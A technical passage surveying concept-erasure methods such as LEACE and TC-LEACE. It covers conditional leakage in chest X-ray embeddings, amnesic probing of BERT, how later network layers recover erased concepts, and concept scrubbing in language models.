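Nonlinear attackers also vary in strength. In the GloVe experiments, the sigmoid kernel did worse than a linear attacker. The even mixture of kernels includes a polynomial kernel, yet it often stayed at 49% while a polynomial attacker reached 98%. If Ravfogel and colleagues had attacked only with the sigmoid kernel and the even mixture, five of their seven erasers would have appeared to remove gender completely, even though a network with one hidden layer could still predict it from the erased vectors with 97%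 accuracy.

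## An attacker who also knows the task label

An attacker often knows more about a person than the erased vector contains, and this side information can reverse an audit's conclusion. In the four-point example, releasing only x₂ hid Z completely, except from someone who knew the sign of x₁.

In bits, the same example has a task label Y and a concept Z that are independent fair coin flips. The erased vector is h(X) = Y XOR Z, which is 1 when Y and Z differ and 0 otherwise. The vector alone gives no information about Z, but an attacker who also knows Y can compute Z as Y XOR h(X).

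In this example, Y alone gives no information about Z, but with the hospital's chest X-rays, the diagnosis alone reveals something about a patient's treatment. An audit therefore has to distinguish between what the attacker learns from the diagnosis and what it learns from the vector.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest tube. Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can therefore guess that the patient has a tube, without seeing any vector. He et al. call this imputation. They call it conditional leakage when the vector helps to distinguish, among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube from those without one. The XOR example has complete conditional leakage and no imputation. An erased vector that contained only the diagnosis would allow imputation but have no conditional leakage.

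The strength of imputation depends on how much more common a collapsed lung is among patients with a tube:

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

Call these two probabilities π₁ and π₀, and suppose an attacker ranks patients by diagnosis alone. To find its AUROC, take one random patient with a tube and one without. The patient with the tube ranks higher if only that patient has a collapsed lung, and a tie counts as half:

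```
AUROC  =  π₁(1 − π₀)  +  ½ [ π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀) ]  =  ½ + β/2
```

If β is negative, the attacker reverses the ranking, so the most it can achieve from the diagnosis alone is ½ + |β|/2. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling.

If the vectors reveal nothing about the tube beyond the diagnosis, attacks on them can't exceed this ceiling, because an attacker would do equally well with the vector of a random patient who has the same diagnosis. An AUROC above the ceiling is therefore evidence of conditional leakage, but an AUROC at or below it doesn't rule leakage out. The XOR example has conditional leakage, yet an attack on the vector alone scores 0.5, exactly the ceiling.

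He and colleagues measure conditional leakage directly, with a conditional AUROC. They give the attacker the diagnosis, compute the attacker's AUROC separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and average the two. They weight each group by the number of pairs that can be formed from one patient with a tube and one without. Knowing the diagnosis can't help the attacker rank two patients who share it, so chance is 0.5 whatever the value of β. As with any attack, a score of 0.5 doesn't prove that nothing leaks. Here, an AUROC above 0.5 in one group may also offset one below 0.5 in the other.

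### Guardedness overall and within each diagnosis

An auditor might want linear guardedness both over the whole population and within each diagnosis. When Y and Z are associated, both can hold only if the vectors lose their linear signal about the diagnosis.

Let q be the share of patients with Y = 1. Let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with a tube among patients with Y = 1 and Y = 0, μ₁ and μ₀ the average erased vectors of these two groups, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between h(X) and Z within them. The law of total covariance then gives

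```
Cov(h(X), Z)  =  (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁  +  q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)
                 within diagnoses      between diagnoses
```

Guardedness over the whole population makes the left side zero, and guardedness within each diagnosis makes c₀ and c₁ zero, so the last term must also be zero. This requires either ρ₁ = ρ₀, which means the diagnosis and the tube are unrelated, or μ₁ = μ₀, which means no linear classifier trained with a convex loss can predict the diagnosis better than a constant guess.

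In an invented example, half of the patients have a collapsed lung. Of these, 80% have a tube, compared with 20% of the others, so β is 0.6. The original vector has one coordinate for the collapsed lung and one for the tube.

| Patients | Share | Original vector | After LEACE | After erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and tube | 40% | (1, 1) | (0.7, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
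| Collapsed lung only | 10% | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.5) | (1, 0.8) |
| Tube only | 10% | (0, 1) | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |
| Neither | 40% | (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.2) |

LEACE makes the second coordinate constant. It also has to equalise the average first coordinate of patients with and without a tube, so it shifts those with a tube down by 0.6 relative to the others. Both groups now average 0.5, but within each diagnosis the patients with a tube have the lower value. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can therefore identify every patient with a tube. Ranking all patients by the first coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.64 for the tube, well below the ceiling of 0.8, so comparing it with the ceiling would not reveal the leak.

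The shift also makes the diagnosis harder to predict. Before erasure, the first coordinate was 1 higher for patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube than for patients with neither. Erasure shrinks this gap to 0.4, so a little noise is enough to confuse the two groups. It widens the gap between patients with only a collapsed lung and patients with only a tube to 1.6, but these patients are rarer. He and colleagues derive the same factors, 1 − β and 1 + β, for normally distributed scores with equal variances and equal separations before erasure. Before erasing anything, an owner can use these factors to estimate how much erasure will hurt linear classifiers.

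A more thorough eraser doesn't solve the problem. If h(X) revealed nothing about the tube within a diagnosis, its distribution among patients with a tube would be a mixture of the distributions for the two diagnoses, with weights π₁ and 1 − π₁. Among patients without a tube, the weights would be π₀ and 1 − π₀. Full independence from the tube requires these two mixtures to be identical. When π₁ and π₀ differ, that happens only if the vectors have the same distribution for both diagnoses, which makes them useless for the task. Obliviator and other erasers that aim for full independence therefore can't remove conditional leakage from a useful vector either. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task label, so it must leave some linear leakage within at least one diagnosis.

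The last column of the table shows the eraser that He and colleagues propose, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). It works like LEACE but removes the directions, at most two, in which the vectors covary with the tube within each diagnosis. In the example, it leaves the first coordinate unchanged and replaces the second with the share of patients with the same diagnosis who have a tube. The erased vector contains no information beyond the diagnosis. The two tube groups still have different averages because TC-LEACE does not enforce guardedness over the whole population. Fitting the eraser requires both labels, but the owner can then apply it to new vectors without knowing either.

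### The chest X-ray study

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts had outlined collapsed lungs and chest tubes. The vectors came mainly from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays without labels. A tube was visible in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of those also showed a collapsed lung. In this dataset, π₁ is about 0.88, π₀ about 0.11 and β about 0.77, which gives a ceiling of 0.886.

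For each attack, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network on patients outside the eraser's training data, and used whichever did better on validation data. The attacker with side information received the diagnosis as an extra input. All figures below are AUROCs.

| | Original vectors | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the tube without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
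| Attack with the diagnosis, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same attack with logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Linear classifier for a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network for a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes both usual audits. A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as it must. An attacker without the diagnosis scores 0.804, below the ceiling, so the vectors appear to reveal no more than the diagnosis would. But an attacker who knows the diagnosis scores 0.771 within diagnosis groups (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). This is above the limit of 0.578 for noise alone, which He and colleagues estimated by shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data.

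The conditional AUROC (0.771) is lower than the ordinary AUROC (0.804) because it leaves out pairs of patients with different diagnoses. Imputation helps on these pairs, which make up about 80% of those in the ordinary AUROC.

The evidence for a linear leak after LEACE is weaker. The logistic attacker scored 0.606, with an interval starting at 0.572, and some of its success may come from the eraser being fitted on other patients. He and colleagues later fitted LEACE on the same vectors it would erase, which made the overall group means exactly equal. The logistic attacker still reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. With TC-LEACE fitted the same way, the attacker reached 0.502 and 0.483. These results agree with the covariance argument, although the linear leak is small.

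LEACE lowers the linear classifier's AUROC much more than the neural network's, and 73% of the linear classifier's drop comes from pairs in which only one of the two patients has a tube. The linear classifier's AUROC for distinguishing X-rays with both a collapsed lung and a tube from X-rays with neither falls from 0.949 to 0.614. Some of the lost accuracy was undesirable, because a classifier that relies on tubes identifies patients whom doctors have already treated. But LEACE also lowers the AUROC for untreated collapsed lungs from 0.886 to 0.808, while TC-LEACE lowers it only to 0.854.

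TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of the loss to the linear classifier, and its conditional leakage on new patients is about the same as LEACE's. An auditor who tested only the attack that doesn't use the diagnosis would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more, because that attack's score rises from 0.804 to 0.857.

These results come from only two medical attributes, and the smallest of the four groups, X-rays that show a tube without a collapsed lung, has only 170 images, or about 34 in each test set. Because the conditional AUROC weights each diagnosis by its number of pairs, these few images account for more than half of the weight. Having so few images also makes it hard to estimate the direction that TC-LEACE should remove for this group, which may be why the logistic attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

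The small group also affected the choice of attacker, because the validation sets contained between one and nine images of this kind, too few to compare attackers within diagnoses. He and colleagues therefore selected attackers by their ordinary AUROC, and sometimes chose the logistic regression for vectors from two other networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. The selected attackers reached conditional AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 after LEACE, but the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. A larger test on face photographs also found strong conditional leakage after LEACE.

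### When erasure adds information

He and colleagues also tested orthogonalisation, which other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray vectors. It regresses the vectors on the protected attribute and subtracts the fitted part, so the owner must know the attribute of every patient whose vector they release. Orthogonalisation increased conditional leakage, raising the neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 for DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP.

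Suppose the vector in the invented example is a single number, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows the diagnosis learns nothing more about the tube from this number. Patients with a tube average 0.6 higher than the others, so orthogonalisation subtracts 0.6 from each of their numbers. The result is 0.4 for patients with both, 1 for a collapsed lung only, −0.6 for a tube only and 0 for neither. Anyone can now tell from the number whether a patient has a tube, even without knowing the diagnosis.

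This can't happen with LEACE, which computes the erased vector from the original vector alone and so can't add information about the patient. LEACE would turn the single number into a constant, which hides the tube but also makes the number useless for the diagnosis. An auditor should therefore check whether an eraser needs Z as an input when it is applied.

### Whether imputation is a privacy violation

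People disagree about whether inferring the tube from the diagnosis should count as a leak. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that it should not. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a higher risk of cancer. The studies didn't violate his privacy, and might have been finished before he was born. They write that to say otherwise "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

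Bun and colleagues were responding to a study that had used census data to predict voters' ethnicity from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate when the data had differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the published results. The study treated this as a weakness of the protection, but they replied that the method is supposed to preserve such patterns. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises a similar objection to comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, since that comparison treats any general knowledge gained as a violation.

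In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang question the assumption that inferring one person's data from other people's records is harmless. They study how much private information such inferences can disclose about an individual when the published answers satisfy differential privacy.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, accept part of each position. Someone who uses a service must be willing to reveal the task label to it, and can't then hide what can be inferred from that label. They call this the task's fundamental leakage and subtract it when they measure what a vector reveals. But they stress that this leakage can still do harm. In a set of face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so a person who agreed to an attractiveness rating would also reveal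 something about their gender, perhaps without expecting to. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers measure which sensitive attributes a task label reveals and tell users.

European data protection law can also give special protection to data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. In a case about medicines ordered online, the CJEU (2024), the EU's highest court, held that the orders were health data because they allow conclusions about a person's health, even if those conclusions are only probable. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes another ruling, in which the name of someone's partner counted as sensitive data because it can reveal the person's sexual orientation. These rulings mean that an organisation can't dismiss an inference merely because it is statistical, though they don't settle how to score an eraser.

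An auditor comparing erasers has good reason to leave imputation out, because no edit to the vectors can change what the diagnosis implies about the tube. Counting imputation would also penalise TC-LEACE for keeping the diagnosis readable. Someone deciding whether to release the vectors at all should count it, especially if the recipients don't already know the diagnoses. An outsider can predict a patient's diagnosis from useful vectors and then infer the tube from it.

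### Other side information

Imputation also requires the attacker to know how the attributes are related, which the attacker can learn from a model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, trained a network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures. Their attacker knew everything in a patient's record except ethnicity, and had some complete records from other patients. It picked the 100 patients who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows the percentage of these picks that were correct. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic.

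| Complete records available to the attacker | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the network | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Access to the network's predictions | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Access to its internal activations | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, the network added almost nothing to imputation. With 50, imputation was no better than picking patients at random, but an attacker who could read the activations was right half the time. An auditor who assumes the attacker already knows the population may therefore attribute too much of an attack's success to imputation. Jayaraman and Evans also found that earlier published attacks generally revealed no more than imputation did, and several were often less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

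An attacker with access to the encoder can create its own training data, so it doesn't need to know Z for any of the released vectors. In the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, the attacker has about 2,600 labelled photographs of its own. It runs them through the encoder and trains a random forest on the resulting vectors and the task labels. If the owner adds an eraser, the attacker must be able to run that too for the attack to work.

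An attacker who has the original X-rays of some patients in the release may be able to reconstruct the eraser. If the encoder is public, as RAD-DINO is, the attacker can compute the original vectors and pair them with the erased ones. LEACE is an affine map, so 769 pairs are generally enough to work out what it does to any 768-dimensional vector. The attacker can't recover what LEACE removed from other patients' vectors, but can turn any X-ray with a known tube status into a training example, so the number of labelled cases in the release no longer limits the attack.

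The attacker may also want to infer an attribute other than the one the owner erased. Stadler and colleagues prove that if no input fully determines its task label, useful vectors cannot protect against every such attacker. For example, if the vectors make the best guess of the task label more than 1.5 times as accurate, then there is some attribute that an attacker who already knows the label can guess more than 1.5 times as accurately with the vectors as without them.

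The theorem doesn't identify this attribute, and it could be one that nobody cares about. In the main experiment, however, which used 12 labelled attributes of faces, every task had at least one attribute for which the attacker's gain exceeded the network's own gain on the task. Training the network to hide the attribute that leaked most reduced that leak, but the attacker's gain on some other attribute was always still larger. A test for chest tubes, even one that gives the attacker the diagnosis, therefore doesn't show what the same vectors reveal about a patient's sex or age.

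## The network's own later layers

When an eraser sits in the middle of a network, the later layers read its output. These layers aren't necessarily weaker adversaries than the hospital that attacks its partner's vectors. They have no labels for the concept and can't train a new probe, but they compute nonlinear functions. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and most language models, they also receive vectors that the eraser may never have edited.

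A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input, such as each word of a text. Each block first uses attention to take weighted averages of information from the vectors at different positions, then applies a small nonlinear network to each position separately. The block adds the results of both steps to the vectors it received. If an eraser removes gender only from the vector for "nurse" in "She is a nurse", the next block's attention can copy gender back from the vector for "she".

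Later layers are also frozen, so like a frozen task head, they may not use gender information that a trained attacker could read. They also weren't trained on erased vectors, so their output may get worse because these vectors differ from their training inputs, even if the layers never used the concept.

Even normalisation, a routine step in transformers, can make a linearly guarded concept readable. If the one-number biographies (0 for women, 1 or −3 for men) are given a second coordinate that is always 1, both groups still have the same mean vector. But when the network divides each vector by its length, the second coordinate stays at 1 for women and averages 0.61 for men, and a linear probe can use the difference.

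### When a linear guarantee covers later layers

In *LEACE*, guardedness covers a whole network if the family V is expressive enough relative to that network. Let f be the function the network applies between the eraser and some later layer. A linear probe at that layer computes b + A·f(h(X)). If V contains every function of this form, guardedness against V rules out all such probes. When V contains only linear predictors, it generally contains all these functions only if f is linear, and even two ReLU units make f nonlinear.

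An auditor doesn't need a guarantee against every possible network, however, because the weights are fixed and f is a single known function. The equal-means theorem applies to f(h(X)) as to any other vector, so linear probes at the later layer fail exactly when the mean of f(h(X)) is the same for every value of Z. An auditor can test this by running the network with the eraser in place and probing the later layer. Equal means at one layer don't imply equal means at the next, so each layer has to be tested separately.

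*LEACE* argues that linear erasure may still be enough in practice, because interpretability research has found that networks can usefully be described as encoding features in linear subspaces. If the later layers get gender information only from a few directions, removing those directions would prevent the layers from using it, however nonlinear they are.

The evidence for linear features doesn't show that everything a network encodes about a concept is linear. When Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to the middle layers of 13 language models, newly trained neural probes still beat the majority guess by about 19 points, averaged over gender, safety and sycophancy. The erased vectors often still contained nonlinear information about the concept, but a trained probe can't show whether the models' own layers would have used it.

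Replacing LEACE with a nonlinear eraser is not always possible here. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator may return vectors with a different number of dimensions, which the next layer can't accept.

### Presence and use

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the linguistic properties that probes find in its vectors. They removed a property with INLP, passed the edited vectors through the rest of the network, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. If the model relies on the property, its accuracy should fall.

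The main experiment edited BERT's last layer, so only the word-prediction layer came after the edit. The input included the word BERT had to predict, which explains the high accuracy before erasure. The control removed the same number of directions, chosen at random.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Linear probe before erasure (majority guess) | Word prediction before erasure | After random removal | After INLP |
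|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

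Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases in BERT's representations, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result shows only that the last step doesn't need them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of erasure.

They also claim that if a probe performs at chance, the model can't be using the information. This doesn't follow for a linear probe, since a nonlinear layer can read Z from the four points even though a linear probe can't. The word-prediction layer's linear scores don't make it safe either, because the layer chooses between thousands of words, and a multiclass choice can reveal a concept that no single score does. Ravfogel and colleagues name *Amnesic Probing* among the works that assumed linear scores were enough to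 make this layer safe.

BERT's errors give some evidence that INLP had removed the intended property. In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid each word, so BERT had to predict it from context. Removing coarse part of speech lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on verbs only from 47% to 35%. In one example, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", as one would expect if it had lost information about which part of speech belonged in the gap.

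### Two controls and their weaknesses

The random-removal control tests whether any edit of the same size would do as much harm. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct property by attaching it to the erased vectors as extra features and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Restoring syntactic dependency raised accuracy only from 7.1% to 73.8%, so INLP had probably removed other useful information too. The control is also lenient, because adding the same features to unedited vectors and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points, so a return to 94% would be less than a full recovery.

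Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiment with three erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before erasure.

| Edit | Syntactic dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
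| Mean Projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Random removal did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so the INLP results give no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean Projection and LEACE did more harm than their random controls for every property. With the correct labels restored, accuracy after either method was between 96.6% and 96.8%. After INLP, accuracy was 87.1% for dependency and 92.2% for fine part of speech.

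The failed control for INLP does not show that BERT ignores these properties either. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 random directions for syntactic dependency. This would normally delete everything, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions. The resulting accuracy was 4.67%, the same as Elazar and colleagues found with hidden words after removing 820 directions. INLP's own directions probably overlapped, so the random edit probably removed more of the vector than INLP did.

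The random control may be too weak for Mean Projection and LEACE, which removed between 12 and 45 directions. Twelve random directions contain on average only 1.6% of a vector's variance, while the directions that separate parts of speech may contain far more. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter control, because the difference between two random groups tends to lie along directions in which the vectors vary a lot.

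### Information that returns

Elazar and colleagues also applied INLP to earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers after the edit. With unmasked input to BERT, later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points when they removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers. When they removed it from the second half of the network, the probes lost 17 to 46 points.

Later layers don't always restore what an eraser removes. For hidden words, erasure at layer 2 left probes on the later layers with only 33% to 42% accuracy, close to the 32% from guessing the majority class.

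A visible word largely determines its own part of speech, so later layers may have recovered the part of speech from whatever still identified the word. They could also have taken it from the markers that BERT adds to a text, which Elazar and colleagues did not edit. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Recovery also makes it harder to tell where a network uses a concept. *LEACE* repeated the experiment with visible words, erasing part of speech from one layer at a time. Erasure before layer 8 had little effect on word prediction, while erasure at layer 11 had the most. The paper suggests that the concept's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11, but erasure there also leaves the network almost no chance to restore the information. Earlier layers may use part of speech just as much, with erasure causing little damage because later layers rebuild it.

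In a recent example, an astronomy model recovered almost all of the erased information. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, which can predict a galaxy's redshift, a measure related to its distance, from an image and brightness measurements. They used LEACE to remove the galaxy's spatial extent after the first of 12 blocks. A linear probe on the average vector explained 90.3% of the variation in extent before erasure and none afterwards. But right after the attention step in block 2, a probe explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% in the unedited network.

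The zero after erasure applied to the average over 585 positions, so the individual vectors could still hold information. Suppose a galaxy has only two positions, the centre and the edge. A compact galaxy has the values 2 and 0, and an extended one has 1 and 1. Both average 1, but attention that puts three quarters of its weight on the centre returns 1.5 for the compact galaxy and 1 for the extended one. Zhang and colleagues don't establish that AION-1 recovered the information this way, but the example shows why an auditor shouldn't test only the average.

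The erasure still did harm despite the recovery. A probe at the end of the network explained 91.8% of the variation in redshift without the eraser and 86.5% with it, while an eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered the figure by only 1.1 points. The recovered information was therefore not a full substitute for what LEACE had removed, even though a probe could read spatial extent almost as well as before.

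The timing of an edit also matters in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), removing one concept's direction from the model Ouro left 71% of its previously correct answers correct. Removing it only during the second loop left all of them correct, which the paper attributes to later loops deriving the content again. In another model, Huginn, removing the direction only in the last stage did as much harm as removing it in every stage.

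### Concept scrubbing

Since later layers can restore a concept, *LEACE* proposes erasing it at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing:

1. Compute the vectors that enter the first layer for a large sample of text.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and the concept labels.
3. Apply this eraser to the vectors.
4. Run the layer on the erased vectors to get the input to the next layer.
5. Fit a new eraser to that input, and continue to the end of the network.

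The order matters because each eraser changes the vectors that reach later layers. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network and then switching them on together can fail. For example, take the four points with a third coordinate x₃, which is 1 when the signs of x₁ and x₂ agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose the next layer computes two numbers:

```
u = x₃
v = |x₁ + x₂| − x₃
```

In the unedited network, v is always 1, because the two terms cancel each other's information about Z. An eraser fitted to this layer removes u and leaves v alone. But the previous layer's eraser sets x₃ to zero, so v becomes 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. With both erasers active, v reveals Z completely. Sequential fitting avoids this, because the second eraser is fitted to the new values of v and removes them.

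Concept scrubbing guarantees that Z can't be linearly predicted at the points where the erasers are applied, at least on the data used to fit them. Between two erasers, a block can still compute Z from the guarded vectors. In AION-1, the information had returned after the attention step, before the end of the block. *LEACE* applies the eraser to each block's input, right after normalisation, which avoids the problem with vector lengths. But in the language models it tested, each block adds its output to a running sum that bypasses this input, so the eraser changes the block's input without removing the concept from the sum.

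### The part-of-speech experiment

*LEACE* applied concept scrubbing to three LLaMA models and four Pythia models, all of which predict the next piece of text. A tagging program supplied the part-of-speech labels. For each model family, the experiment used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and about another 4.2 million to test the models. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, so higher numbers are worse.

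| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

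Random erasure removes a random subspace at every layer, of the same rank as the one LEACE removes, and uses a new one for each batch of text. It had little effect on the loss, while LEACE more than doubled it in every model. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older eraser that also achieves linear guardedness, did much more damage than LEACE. It raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. Both methods remove the directions that covary with part of speech but leave different vectors behind.

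One reason is that SAL doesn't adjust for correlations between features. In the earlier coin-flip example, a later layer that reads the coin flip from the second coordinate can still do so after LEACE but not after an orthogonal projection. SAL also has no bias term. If a coordinate it removes has an average of 5, SAL sets it to 0, while LEACE leaves it at 5. A frozen unit that normally receives values near 5 may behave very differently when it receives 0, even if it never used the concept.

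*LEACE* concludes that SAL alone would have led to an overestimate of how much the models use part of speech. The LEACE method could also lead to an overestimate. It makes the smallest mean squared change to the vectors, but later layers may be far more sensitive to some changes than to others of the same size.

The last row of the table supports this concern. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone uses no part-of-speech information from the context, yet three of the four Pythia models did worse than this after LEACE, and all seven models did worse after SAL. The frozen layers must have responded badly to the edited vectors, because missing information can't fully explain these results. A predictor adapted to the erased vectors could always fall back on the token frequencies.

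### When damage understates use

Erasing a concept can also damage a network less than the network's use of that concept would suggest. Researchers have studied this by ablating parts of a network, or replacing their output with zeros or other uninformative values. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found compensation for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, but describes it as imperfect and noisy.

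Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair comes from some later components that always push against an earlier component's signal, and push less when an ablation weakens it. On this account, the network does not react to the damage. Their model predicts that a component's response changes linearly with the strength of the signal, as it did for 68 of the 81 components they examined in four language models. The −x₃ in the scrubbing example works in the same way, since it was there before the erasure but had a visible effect only afterwards.

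The disagreement over the mechanism makes little difference to an auditor, because on either account removing a part that normally matters can change the output only slightly. In AION-1, the attention head that best encoded spatial extent explained 76.7% of the variation in it, but ablating this head barely changed the redshift predictions. The other eleven heads in the block together still explained 77.1%. A different head had the largest effect on redshift predictions of any in the block, even though probes found only weak information in its output about the dust dimming the galaxies whose predictions it improved most.

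These studies give good reason not to treat a small drop in performance as proof that a concept is unimportant. They don't show how often networks compensate for LEACE, because they ablate components or single directions instead of applying an eraser with a linear guarantee.

### Testing later layers

An auditor can test for recovery by running the network with the eraser on and training new linear probes at each later layer, using data not used to fit the eraser. The probes should cover individual positions as well as averages. If the probes recover the concept, the auditor can repeat the test with the eraser applied at every position. A large drop in recovery would suggest that the concept came from unedited positions, while continued recovery would suggest that nonlinear information survived in the edited vectors.

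A probe trained at a later layer before erasure is also useful. If it still works with the eraser applied, the concept has probably returned in a form that the frozen layers were trained to use. A probe trained after erasure may instead rely on information that those layers don't use.

The output needs a separate test, with a control edit that changes the vectors by a similar amount. Matching only the number of removed directions is not enough, as the random controls for BERT show. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used stricter controls in its search for attention heads that act as backups. It compared removing a known group of three heads with removing each of 16 other groups, selected from 5,000 to cause similar damage at similar depth. Removing the known group identified the backups with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.40 for the other groups. The paper also kept the normalisation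 factors from the unedited run, so that rescaling would not be mistaken for repair.

Even a well-matched control doesn't show whether the output still depends on Z. An auditor can test this by changing Z in the input with the eraser on and checking whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of change to the input of the unedited AION-1, replacing each galaxy's image with a compact spot or a blurred version while keeping the brightness the model received the same. The share of variation in redshift that the model explained fell from 93.1% to 55.6% with the spot and to 76.6% with the blur. Running the same substitutions with LEACE in place would test whether the network still uses spatial extent by any route, including ones no probe has found.

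## Someone who can change the model's weights

A developer who downloads a network with a built-in eraser can train it further, or remove or replace parts of it, perhaps only to improve its profession predictions. An audit of the current vectors may then no longer apply, depending on whether the developer changes the layers after the eraser, the layers before it, or the eraser itself.

### Training the layers after the eraser

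Suppose the encoder and the eraser stay fixed, and the developer trains only the layers that read h(X). For a new person, these layers compute some function g of h(X), and the data-processing inequality limits what their output can reveal:

I(Z; g(h(X))) ≤ I(Z; h(X))

This holds for any weights, so training can't restore what h(X) no longer contains.

The later layers may have another input S, such as a transformer's unedited vectors at other positions. The bound is then

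I(Z; g(h(X), S)) ≤ I(Z; h(X)) + I(Z; S | h(X))

and training can recover whatever S adds. LEACE usually leaves the first term above zero as well. A developer who trains the later layers is then a nonlinear attacker with a particular architecture, and the attacks on fixed vectors already cover this case.

### Training the layers before the eraser

If the developer retrains the encoder, its vectors will differ from those used to fit the eraser. If the new group means differ by d′, the means after LEACE differ by Md′, where M is the eraser's fixed matrix. For a binary concept, linear guardedness therefore holds only if d′ still lies along the one direction that M removes.

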